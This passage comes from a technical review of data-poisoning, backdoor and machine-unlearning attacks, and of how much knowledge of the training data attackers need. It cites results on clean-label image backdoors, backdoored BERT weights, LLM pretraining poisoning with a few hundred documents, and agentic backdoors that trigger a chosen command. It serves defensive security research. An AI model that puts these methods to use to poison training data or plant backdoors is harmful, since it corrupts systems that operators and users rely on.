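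The formula also assumes a random sample, but colluders supply their own photographs, which tend to resemble each other. Suppose ten users each supply ten cat photographs, and any two by the same user have a correlation of 0.1 in some feature. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 100 photographs are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, or only 18 if the correlation is 0.5. The squared error would be about 0.02 in the first case and 0.055 in the second.

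### How firm are the percentages?

The general trend of damage rising with p is fairly solid. In all twelve combinations of dataset and method, excluding amnesiac unlearning, the fully informed attacker did more damage than the attacker who knew 10%. In ten of them, damage also rose at each step from the lowest p to 10%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce these results.

The individual figures are much less reliable. On Fashion-MNIST with the second-order method, the damage was 22.2 points at p = 0.01, 14.1 at p = 0.05 and 28.0 at p = 0.1. Knowing more of the data shouldn't make the attack eight points weaker and then fourteen points stronger. An unlucky sample of images at p = 0.05 could explain the drop, but with the negative gradient method the damage rose from 11.7 points at p = 0.01 to 30.6 at p = 0.05. If Ma and colleagues used the same images for both methods, some of the variation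 must come from the unlearning itself.

Ma and colleagues report a single figure for each setting and don't show how much it varies across random subsets or training runs. The increase from 14.0 to 17.9 points on CIFAR-10, which raises the share from 72% to 91%, is only half the size of the reversal on Fashion-MNIST. It may well be real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

In 2025, Jasiorski and colleagues repeated their unlearning runs and found that accuracy can vary greatly between them. They made a CIFAR-10 model forget 25 images of deer, five times with each of two approximate methods. The method that adds noise to the parameters left an average accuracy of 62%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The other left an average of 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A researcher could infer almost nothing about who had prepared the deleted images from a single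 run of the first method.

The full-knowledge damage, D(1), is also uncertain, and every percentage depends on it. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues report a second CIFAR-10 test with apparently the same settings as the main one: the same number of images, attacker's network and victim's network. The negative gradient method caused a loss of 38.8 points, about twice the 19.6 points in the main test. If 38.8 points were the better estimate of D(1), the attacker with a tenth of the data would have done 46% of the full damage instead of 91%.

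The amnesiac unlearning results on CIFAR-10 don't show whether knowing more of the data helps the attacker. Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, and the attack left the model at about 10% at every known fraction. An attacker with 2% of the data already reduces the model to guessing, so one with all of it can't do visibly more damage. CIFAR-100 has the same problem, with accuracies of 2% or 3% where guessing gives 1%. A fairer test would give the attacker fewer images, perhaps one or two per category. On MNIST, where the model stayed well above guessing, the damage from amnesiac unlearning rose with the known fraction as expected, from 56% to 95% of the full damage.

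The largest gap is at p = 0, since Ma and colleagues didn't measure D(0) on any of these four datasets. The percentages in the tables are therefore only upper limits on the recovered share R(p). For CIFAR-10, the damage at p = 0.02 supplies a lower limit, if an uninformed attacker would have done no more:

| CIFAR-10, unlearning method | R(0.05) | R(0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
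| First-order | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Second-order | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.65 to 0.78 |

The missing baseline makes only a modest difference at 10%, because the attacker was already close to causing the full damage, but it makes the 5% result much harder to interpret. Including the random variation between runs would widen these ranges further.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment or published a rebuttal since 2024. Jasiorski and colleagues cite the attack but tested different ones. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) divides existing attacks into those that need preparation before the deletion, such as poisoning or planting duplicates, and those that compare the model before and after. Ma and colleagues' attack needs preparation. Other researchers have continued to find ways to misuse unlearning, which supports the general claim that deletion requests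 are a security risk, but no later test seems to have measured how the damage from Ma and colleagues' attack changes with p.

### Why exact retraining escapes the effect

If the developer deletes the attacker's 100 condensed images and retrains from scratch, the new model is trained on the other 50,000 images, which contain everything the condensed images summarised. It would lose little accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained models with and without condensed images, and the accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.7% without them and 89.5% with them.

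All of the damage in the tables therefore comes from the error in approximate unlearning. With exact unlearning, D(p) is about zero for every p, so knowing more of the data gives this attacker no advantage.

Jasiorski and colleagues found the same contrast with randomly chosen deletions. Full retraining lost almost no accuracy even after they removed 30% of the training images. The approximate method that adds noise reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to chance after they removed 5%, whatever settings they tried. With a second approximate method and 5% of the images removed, accuracy was 27% when the limit on the size of each update was 3, and 88% when the limit was 1 and the other settings were the same. That fits the suspicion that oversized updates cause some of the damage in Ma and colleagues' experiments, though nobody seems to have tested a tighter limit against condensed images.

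The sharded scheme of Bourtoule and colleagues would also protect accuracy, but the attacker could still force the operator to retrain nearly the whole system. If the operator has spread the 100 images at random over 20 shards, nearly every shard will contain at least one of them and will need retraining when they are all deleted.

Operators who don't have the resources for exact retraining may be able to repair the model after unlearning, which Ma and colleagues' rules forbid. In Jasiorski and colleagues' test with the 25 deer, a typical noise-based run left accuracy at 67%. One pass over the remaining training data, with or without replacement images, raised it to about 90%, compared with 91% for full retraining. Repair worked less well when they deleted 25 MNIST images chosen to cause problems. Accuracy fell to 12% with one method, and a single pass raised it to 75% at best.

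Some mitigations work within the ban on using other people's data. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) proposes a way to limit over-unlearning, especially near the boundaries between categories, without retained data. Testing this method could help show how much of the damage Ma and colleagues report depends on the unlearning methods they chose.

### Flagging data that is costly to unlearn

Ma and colleagues ran four common poison detectors on CIFAR-10. The detectors caught between 57.5% and 100% of the images from three backdoor attacks, but none of the condensed images. A fifth detector, which trains a model on scrambled labels to expose the poison, also missed them. This is not very surprising, since the detectors look for images that behave differently from clean data, and the condensed images were designed to resemble it. The tests don't show whether a person looking through the uploads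 would find the synthetic images strange.

One proposal is to change what counts as poison in systems that offer unlearning. Data would be treated as suspicious if it were unusually hard to unlearn but otherwise normal. This difficulty was measured as how much an image must be altered before a model trained on it has the same error on it as a model that never saw it. Condensed images needed much larger alterations than ordinary ones. An automatic system could flag such images for an administrator to investigate.

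This calculation requires a model trained without the suspicious images. An operator who has one has already done the exact retraining and can use that model. A practical version would have to rely on something easier to compute, and Ma and colleagues suggest watching how much computation each deletion takes and how much the error on the deleted data changes.

False alarms could also be a problem, and the paper doesn't measure them. In Triantafillou and colleagues' example, a single star among many circles is hard to forget because nothing else in the data resembles it. A contributor with unusual photographs may look just like an attacker, but has the same right as other contributors to have them deleted. The operator can therefore use the flag only to decide how to carry out the deletion, for instance by retraining exactly in suspicious cases, and not whether to carry it out.

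*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) argues that filtering unlearning requests does little against attackers whose requests contain only legitimate data. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) warns that auditing the submitted forget set may not rule out a stealthy attack.

Ma and colleagues' other suggestion, measuring accuracy on a set of validation images after every deletion, looks more practical. With 10,000 validation images and an accuracy near 90%, the measurement's random error is about 0.3 points, so a loss of 11 points would be obvious. An attacker could try to hide the loss by withdrawing the 100 images one at a time. If the losses added up, a total of 17.9 points would be about 0.18 points per request, too little to notice. The operator should therefore compare each new model with the last fully retrained one, as well as with the model from just before the latest request.

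## Replacing training data with related data from elsewhere

Every attacker in the previous section's tests had seen at least 1% of the training set. An attacker without colluders has seen only their own contributions, but can still collect data from elsewhere. Data from a different source that stand in for the training set are an out-of-distribution proxy. How much a proxy helps depends on what it shares with the training set. Suppose the 50,000-image pool consists of photographs of ten kinds of animal that people uploaded to one website:

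| Substitute | Example for the animal pool | What it shares with the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the same distribution | Other uploads to the same website | Everything except the particular images |
| Same task, different domain | Drawings of the same ten animals | The categories and their typical shapes |
| Some categories in common | A public photo collection with four of the ten animals | Part of the task, and perhaps the style |
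| No categories in common | Photographs of furniture | General features such as edges and textures |

Other uploads to the same website come from the same distribution as the training set and differ from it only by chance. Suciu and colleagues' malware test suggests that they can be almost as useful to an attacker as the same number of real training examples.

The order of the other rows is only a rough guide. For example, a model trained on photographs of furniture may process photographs of animals better than one trained on woodcuts of the same animals.

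### Plain digits for digits on photographs

Ma and colleagues also tested their unlearning attack with two proxies, which the attacker condensed in place of real training images.

One victim trained on MNIST-M, which has 60,000 colour images of handwritten digits on natural backgrounds. The attacker used MNIST, the plain greyscale digits, and contributed 20 images per digit, or 0.33% of the training set. The other victim trained on small photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as cats, dogs and cars. The attacker used CIFAR-10 and contributed five images per class, or 1% of the training set. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost after the attack than after an ordinary deletion.

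| Target and share contributed | Negative gradient | First-order | Second-order | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M, 0.33% | 23.7 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 11.6 |
| MNIST-M, 0.50% | 37.8 | 29.9 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| MNIST-M, 0.66% | 47.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 37.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 22.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 16.0 |

An attacker who had seen no MNIST-M images could therefore do a lot of damage. Excluding amnesiac unlearning, the damage on Tiny-ImageNet was much smaller, even though the attacker contributed three times as large a share of the training set. CIFAR-10 may be a worse proxy for Tiny-ImageNet than MNIST is for MNIST-M. But the two victim models also differ in other ways, and nobody measured how much damage an attacker with the real training data could do to either.

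MNIST is also an unusually close proxy for MNIST-M, a variant that combines MNIST digits with natural scenes. The attacker may have seen the digits used in many of the training images, just without the backgrounds, even though p is 0 when counted in whole images.

The Tiny-ImageNet accuracies are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a test set of only 300 images. On a test set that size, a loss of six points is 18 images, and a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. All eight differences have the same sign, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

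Contributing more images didn't always do more harm. On Tiny-ImageNet, the damage with second-order unlearning fell from 10.7 to 7.3 points when the attacker's share doubled, a difference of ten test images. With amnesiac unlearning it fell from 22 to 16 points, although the model's final accuracy was also lower, at 39% instead of 48%. The damage is the difference between the harm from deleting the attacker's images and the harm from deleting ordinary ones, and deleting the larger number of ordinary images had also become more harmful.

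It's also unclear how much the condensing contributed. A plain digit is out of place among digits on photographs, so the model may have to learn it separately, and unlearning any plain digit could then damage the model more. Ma and colleagues measured how much a model's error on the condensed images changes when it trains without them. The change was larger than for ordinary MNIST-M images, which they take as a sign that condensed images carry more information, but ordinary MNIST digits might well show the same effect. Unlearning 200 ordinary MNIST digits would distinguish between the two explanations.

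### One real class and a proxy for the rest

*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combined a proxy with real examples from a single class. The attack plants a backdoor without changing any labels. To make the model classify every image with a certain pattern as a bird, the attacker adds the pattern only to pictures of birds, so the poisoned images look correctly labelled to a human inspector.

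The attacker trains a surrogate model on the proxy, then trains it a little more on the birds. They use it to design the pattern δ:

choose δ to minimise the surrogate's total error on x + δ over the known birds x, with a limit on how much δ may change any pixel.

The pattern makes the surrogate more confident that pictures of birds show birds. Zeng and colleagues argue that such a pattern depends mainly on what birds have in common and much less on the model's boundary between birds and other classes. This would explain why the attacker doesn't need images from the other classes.

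For CIFAR-10, the proxy was Tiny-ImageNet with any shared classes removed. The attacker poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images (0.05%). The victim's model then classified 97.4% of non-bird test images as birds when they carried a strengthened version of the pattern. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a different proxy and the same poisoning rate, the attack's success rate was 85.8%. On a set of celebrity faces, with a second face collection as the proxy, poisoning three of 12,454 images gave a success rate of 99.9%.

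With the same 25 images, three earlier attacks that also keep the correct labels succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though their attackers could use every class. Narcissus optimises its pattern, while the earlier attacks use arbitrary ones, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing less of the data helps. Measuring the value of the missing classes would require running Narcissus with a surrogate trained on all of CIFAR-10, which the comparison doesn't do.

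One experiment varies the surrogate. The attack succeeded 85.9% of the time when the attacker trained the surrogate only on the proxy, and 97.4% after five rounds of extra training on bird images. With fifteen rounds, success fell to 83.8%, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The attacker with the proxy-trained surrogate still used real bird images to design the pattern, so 85.9% isn't a result for p = 0.

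### Choosing which images to poison

Narcissus adds its pattern to randomly chosen images of birds. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who supplies one class could choose images more effectively. A model can recognise a typical bird without the pattern, so it is more likely to learn the pattern from birds that are hard to recognise, where the pattern helps it classify the image.

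Hard images are difficult to find without data from the other classes. The attacker can run their images through a public pre-trained model and pick those whose features are furthest from their nearest neighbours. Alternatively, they can train a surrogate model on their class plus proxy data for the other classes, then pick the images with the highest error.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Narcissus with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 56% of the time when they chose the images at random, 90% with hard images and 13% with easy ones. The original study, however, reported 97% with the same number of random images. Different target classes or training settings may explain the 41-point gap, which is much larger than the 11.5 points that the extra training on birds added. A success rate from one laboratory is therefore weak evidence of a proxy's value in another.

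Nguyen and colleagues also used the same proxy, Tiny-ImageNet, for two different targets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. For each target, they compared each method of choosing images with random choice in 18 combinations of model, trigger pattern and budget. When the surrogate kept the proxy's 200 classes separate, the images chosen with it beat random ones in all 18 CIFAR-10 tests but only 8 of the 18 traffic-sign tests. In one traffic-sign test, the attack's success rate was 17%, compared with 25% for random images. When the surrogate treated the whole proxy as a single class, the chosen images beat random ones in every test on both targets, though sometimes only slightly. A proxy that differs greatly from the target can therefore lead an attacker to choose worse images than random selection would, depending on how they use the proxy.

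The public pre-trained models also beat random choice in all of these tests, and the attacker doesn't need to collect a proxy to use them. They still give the attacker outside knowledge, because their developers trained them on millions of photographs.

### A current defence

In *SAGE* (October 2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues tested these attacks against a defence that starts from a few examples checked by an expert, typically 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. The defence removes training images that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. The defender also relies on proxy data, because the model used to measure resemblance is trained on CIFAR-100.

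| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without defence | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Hard images, BadNets pattern | 90% | 27% |
| Hard images, Blended pattern | 94% | 46% |
| Hard images, SIG pattern | 94% | 34% |

The defence lowered accuracy by 2.4 points against Narcissus and by at most half a point against the other attacks. An older defence, activation clustering, reduced Narcissus's success rate further, to 4%, but lowered accuracy by five points and barely affected the other three attacks.

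These attackers poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set, while the original Narcissus experiment poisoned only 25. The larger number makes poisoned images easier for the defender to find. An expert who inspects random images and recognises every poisoned one needs about 200 inspections on average to find two when there are 500, but about 3,800 when there are 25. However, Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this general kind. They also didn't test attackers who know about the defence and make their poisoned images more varied to escape it.

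### Several proxies against the same victim

The clearest comparison between full knowledge of the training data and the use of proxy data comes from a study of language models, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). The attacker poisons the model instead of the data, by publishing a pre-trained model with a hidden backdoor. The victim downloads it and trains it further on their own task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. If the backdoor survives this training, a rare trigger word such as "cf" makes the model classify a negative review as positive.

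The attacker needs data to prepare a backdoor that will survive the victim's further training. With "full data knowledge", they have the entire dataset the victim will use for that training, so p = 1. With "domain shift", they have only a proxy dataset for a similar task. When the victim's data were film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the proxies were reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

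Kurita and colleagues compared three methods. BadNet trains the model on examples with the trigger. RIPPLe adds a penalty when the backdoor and the victim's task would change the parameters in opposite directions. RIPPLES also gives the trigger words a starting representation close to that of words such as "great".

With the victim's usual training settings, almost every attack succeeded close to 100% of the time, so full knowledge of the training data could hardly improve the results. The exception was BadNet, which succeeded 100% of the time with Yelp or Amazon reviews but only 14.5% with IMDb reviews. IMDb reviews are about films, like the target dataset, so an evaluator might well have picked them as the closest proxy and concluded that BadNet needs the real data.

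A higher learning rate and smaller training batches made the backdoor harder to preserve. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the trigger turned positive. In a model without a backdoor, the figure was 6.3%.

| Method | Full knowledge | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.5 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| RIPPLe | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| RIPPLES | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

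After subtracting the 6.3%, RIPPLES did between 77% and 87% of the full-knowledge damage with every proxy. RIPPLe did 53% with IMDb but only 9% with Amazon. The best proxy was Yelp for BadNet, IMDb for RIPPLe and Amazon for RIPPLES, so no single ranking of these proxies holds for all three attacks. Tuning may explain part of this, since Kurita and colleagues chose the settings of RIPPLe and RIPPLES on IMDb data.

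A proxy can also make an attack easier to notice. When the target was a spam filter, RIPPLES got 60.5% of spam containing the trigger past the filter using a proxy, slightly more than the 57.8% with full knowledge. But the filter's macro F1 on ordinary email (which averages its performance on spam and on legitimate messages) was 68.8 with the proxy, compared with 98.8 with full knowledge, and few operators would deploy a filter with the lower score.

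These experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer ones. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, ran a similar test for a privacy attack. The attacker practises on a model trained with the attacker's own data, then tries to work out whether another model has unlearned an image, kept it or never trained on it. Replacing the practice data with a different image collection reduced the attack's score by at most 1.54 points. The attack relies on how the model's confidence changes after unlearning, and this change may be similar for many kinds of images. The result is weak evidence about poisoning attacks, where the content of the images matters more.

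### What "no knowledge" leaves in

Ma and colleagues describe their attacker without colluders as having no knowledge of the training data. That attacker still knows the task is to recognise digits and has thousands of labelled digits in another style. It also knows all ten categories, which it needed to know to prepare images for each.

The label fits Narcissus even less well. Han and colleagues write that the attacker designs the pattern "without any knowledge of the victim's training set", but the attacker has real examples of the target class. An attacker with every bird image in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so p = 0.1, the same share that the best-informed colluders had in Ma and colleagues' tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, a full class is 500 of 100,000 images, so p is only 0.005.

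Some of these attackers supply the whole target class, as in Nguyen and colleagues' scenario. On CIFAR-10, p is then 0.1 if the images the attacker supplies are counted and 0 if they aren't. The higher figure is more informative here, unlike in most cases, because the attack depends on the class that the attacker knows completely.

An evaluator who uses a proxy should therefore describe it in more detail than "public data", giving its source, its number of examples, whether they are labeled, which categories it shares with the target, and whether the attacker also has any real training examples. The evaluator should also check the proxy for duplicates of training examples, since public collections often overlap and even a few shared images would make p greater than 0.

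If the proxy and the target share categories, a simple way to measure how close they are is to train a model on the proxy and see how accurately it classifies the target's test images. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the proxy will suit a particular attack, as the results with IMDb, Yelp and Amazon suggest. It is safer to try several proxies that a real attacker could obtain, report all the results, and use the most damaging one to estimate the risk.

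### Expressing a proxy as a known fraction

An operator might want to know whether a proxy helps an attacker as much as knowing 1% of the real data or 10%. Comparing the MNIST-M results with the results on MNIST at different known fractions suggests a different answer for each attack method. With the negative gradient method, the attacker with the proxy did 23.7 points of damage, slightly more than the 23.0 points done by an attacker with all of MNIST. The proxy appears to be equivalent to about 10% of the data with the first-order method and a little under 5% with the second-order method.

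None of these figures means anything. The proxy attacker faced a different victim and contributed twice the share of images, 0.33% instead of 0.17%. A proxy can only be worth a certain p for a particular target, attack and budget, so an evaluator has to test both kinds of attacker under the same conditions:

1. Fix the target dataset, the victim's training, the attack method and the attack budget k.
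2. Measure the damage when the attacker has random samples of the real training set, at several values of p and with several samples at each.
3. Measure the damage when the attacker has only the proxy.
4. Find the value of p at which the two attackers do equal damage.

For MNIST-M, this would mean giving the attacker 1%, 5%, 10% and then 100% of the images, with 200 condensed images each time, and comparing the damage with that done by the attacker who has MNIST.

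The value of p equivalent to a proxy will usually be a range. Suppose the attacker's 100 images in the animal pool cause a loss of 8 points at p = 0.01 and 12 points at p = 0.1, and an attacker with a proxy causes a loss of 10. Linear interpolation makes the proxy equivalent to p = 0.055, while interpolation on a logarithmic scale for p gives 0.032. An error of up to one point in the proxy result could put the second figure anywhere between 0.018 and 0.056. The most precise estimate we can justify from these measurements is "between 1% and 10%". If the damage has already reached its maximum, as with amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, we can't narrow the range at all, because every value of p matches.

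The amount of data matters as well as its source. In the malware test, attackers with a much larger set of other apps did about as well as those with a tenth of the real training apps, though the sets may have overlapped. An evaluator can separate the effects of size and source by also testing a proxy dataset with as many examples as the attacker's sample of real data.

An attacker who has colluders can also download public data, so a complete test would also include an attacker who has both. If the proxy alone lowers the model's accuracy by 10 points, and the proxy together with 5,000 real images lowers it by 13, the photographs shared by other users have added only three points to the damage.

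## Attacks that need little knowledge of the dataset

Some attackers don't need a proxy because they rely on something other than data, such as access to the model or a pattern that nobody else uses. Lowering p in a test of such an attack changes little, and keeping the dataset secret gives the operator little protection.

### Access to the model

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, studied a user who asks a server to forget images it never trained on. The user takes a few images, alters their pixels and submits them as a deletion request. The objective is:

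choose X to maximise the error on R of the model U(θ, X).

Here θ is the trained model, U(θ, X) is the model after it has unlearned the submitted images X, and R is the retain set. An ordinary poisoning attacker needs the clean data to predict what training will do. In an unlearning attack, the model is already trained, so the training data appear only in R, which the attacker uses to measure the damage.

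An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the error after unlearning, because the unlearning method is a known calculation on the parameters. A black-box attacker instead makes small random changes to the pixels, measures how the error changes, and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it.

The table shows results for the negative gradient method on CIFAR-10. Each figure is how many more points of retain-set accuracy the model lost than it did from unlearning ordinary images.

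| Images submitted | White-box | Prepared on the attacker's own model | Black-box | Black-box, starting from CIFAR-100 images | Black-box, starting from random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 30.7 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.6 | 20.9 |

An attacker with white-box access could ruin the model with ten images. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the white-box loss averaged 32 points with ten images and 97 points with a hundred.

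The second column of results is for an attacker who could train on CIFAR-10 but had no access to the victim's model. With a hundred images, this attacker did less than 4 points of damage, compared with 92 for the attacker who had the model. Access to the model therefore helped far more than access to the dataset.

The black-box results call for some caution because the paper's text reports a loss of up to 89.6 points on CIFAR-10, but the largest loss in its table is 42.1. An attacker who started from random pixels also did more damage than one who started from real training images, so having training images was no advantage in this test.

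Huang and colleagues describe the attackers in the last two columns as having no access to the training data. But the published search procedure uses the error on the retain set after each trial deletion. An attacker without access to that set would have to measure the error on other images. That would probably work, because in the white-box tests accuracy on held-out images fell by 80 to 82 points, nearly as much as on the retain set.

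The trial deletions are a bigger obstacle. A search of 1,000 steps needs at least 2,000 of them, and the attacker has to learn the resulting error each time. An ordinary service would actually carry out every request, so the attacker couldn't try deletions out first. No later test seems to have replaced this feedback with information an ordinary user could get.

Two variants of the unlearning method also train on the retain set to protect accuracy. They didn't stop the white-box attack, whose largest accuracy loss was at least 89 points for every request size on both datasets. This is probably because the method handles up to 100 images in a single step. Before that step, the model still performs well on the retain set, so training on that set corrects almost nothing.

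Requests that start from random pixels or CIFAR-100 images are easier to detect, because no stored training image resembles them. An attacker can avoid this by slightly altering training images that they contributed themselves, so they don't need to know anyone else's. Huang and colleagues compared these altered images with JPEG copies of genuine images, which honest users might send. Their detectors often did worse than guessing, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the JPEG copies were.

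A hash check would reject all altered images, along with honest users' JPEG copies. Huang and colleagues suggest finding the stored image closest to the submitted one and unlearning that instead.

### Choosing which genuine images to delete

Even if the server unlearns only genuine training images, the attacker can still choose which ones. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set with the negative gradient method. The model misclassified 30.9% of the retain set after unlearning the worst of these sets, compared with 3.8% after a normal deletion.

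A user who picks ten images blindly has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing that much damage. To find such a set deliberately, an attacker needs:

- the candidate images, and the right to have them deleted;
- the trained model or a close copy, and the unlearning method, to try out each deletion;
- some labelled images on which to measure the error.

None of this requires other contributors' training images. An attacker with 100 images of their own can form about 17 trillion different sets of ten. If they have the model, they can try thousands of these sets with p no higher than the share they contributed. However, one person's photographs may be too similar to include a very harmful set, and Huang and colleagues drew their sets from all the training images.

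An attacker without the model would have to train a stand-in, so knowledge of the data would matter again. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a set that damages one model also damages another trained on the same images.

Exact retraining removes most of this opportunity. In a smaller test with 500 random forget sets of each size, the choice of images mattered slightly more when the set was larger, because the model then had less data left to train on. Any remaining damage comes from losing the images, so the attacker would have to know what the rest of the pool lacks. Deng and colleagues' proof about blind deletion applies here.

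### A trigger that nobody else uses

To plant a backdoor, the attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary data, such as an odd string of characters.

A simplified calculation shows why the other data may matter little. Suppose the model adds an amount v to its score for the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. Examples without the trigger give training no reason to change v, so only the attacker's k examples move it. In one pass through the data,

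total change in v = η × (sum of (1 − q) over the k poisoned examples),

where η is the step size and q is the probability that the model already gives to the attacker's label when it reaches that example. The clean examples matter only through q, which is close to zero if the model would otherwise never behave this way. Adding a million clean examples therefore hardly changes the result.

In the Lasso attack, by contrast, the attacker had to find a feature that other people's data had already brought close to being selected. A backdoor attacker adds their own feature and only has to know that it is rare in the distribution, which doesn't require knowing the particular sample. Peinemann and colleagues' proof that one poisoned example can be enough applies to similarly simple models. In a large neural network, the trigger shares parameters with everything else, so clean training can partly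 undo the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger.

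The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

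The researchers didn't compare attackers with different knowledge of the data. But preparing the gibberish documents takes only some ordinary text and a trigger, and 250 of them are enough for the attack to succeed. Full knowledge might reduce the number needed, but it could hardly improve an attack that already succeeds. The evaluator should therefore report D(0) instead of R(p).

These results cover only a few simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor.

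*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who knew nothing about the clean data mixture, the model or the training procedure. The attacker wanted an agent, a model that operates a computer, to run a chosen command when it met a trigger. About 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training text, planted a backdoor that survived later training on clean data. Given 32 attempts at each task, the largest model ran the command in 92.7% of cases when the trigger was a certain kind of file path, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string.

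The success rate was 1.4% with only 2,500 documents and the rare string, compared with 20.0% for a matching run with the full number of documents. A few hundred documents may therefore be far too few for a more complex behaviour, or for one that has to survive later training. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results don't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

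Not knowing the format of the later training data seemed to matter. Some of the poison imitated conversations between a user and an agent, and the attacker had to guess how the developer would format them. This poison succeeded at most 3.2% of the time in the finished large model, while documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose reached 92.7%. Hu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the right format, so the gap may have other causes.

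### When the clean data do matter

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They trained a small classifier on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data.

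Without the ordinary images, every 0 to 4 in the training set has both a patch and the label 7, so the model can learn to predict the label from the digit's shape. Including the ordinary images prevents this, so the model learns to use the patch instead. In one of Clarke and colleagues' language-model tests, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own, but adding 100,000 clean examples made the backdoor work 72% of the time.

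The attacker can benefit from the clean examples without seeing them. In a shared pool of photographs, everyone else supplies ordinary pictures of the same animals. The fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues also provided this contrast, since it included one refused harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned one. The result matters more for testing, because an operator who trains a model on suspicious examples alone may wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

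The number of poisoned examples isn't decisive for every goal either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training text grew. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly

C × ε^a,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. If this holds as datasets grow, an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general must contribute more poison to a larger pool. The attack budget then protects the operator, and it would do so even if the attacker had read the whole dataset.

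### Asking a language model to forget

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) describes an attacker who contributes nothing to the training data and doesn't need to have seen any of it. The attacker wants a language model to lose its knowledge of a target, such as Nintendo, without asking for that directly. Language models represent different things in overlapping ways, so unlearning one can damage what the model knows about another. The attacker therefore requests the removal of things whose representations overlap with the target's, though they may have no obvious connection to it.

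The study scored the models' answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over two models, three subject areas and two unlearning methods, the score fell by 0.33 for the targets and by 0.08 for unrelated things. When the attacker submitted the same number of random requests, the targets' score fell by only 0.05.

The attacker therefore has to know what to request, but learns this from a model. An attacker who couldn't inspect the victim's model used another from the same family. With a much smaller model, the targets' score fell by 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for an attacker who could read the victim's parameters. With a larger one, the damage was closer to that of the attacker with parameter access, and sometimes slightly greater. The study's explanation is that the models had similar training data, so a related model may serve partly as a proxy for the dataset.

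The operator's rules about who may request which removals probably matter more than p. The attacker could request the removal of anything in a pool of up to 100,000 people, places and other things. The search found a suitable request for 1,069 medical targets with the full pool, but for only 273 with a pool of 10,000. A service that lets people remove only information about themselves would leave an attacker far less choice.

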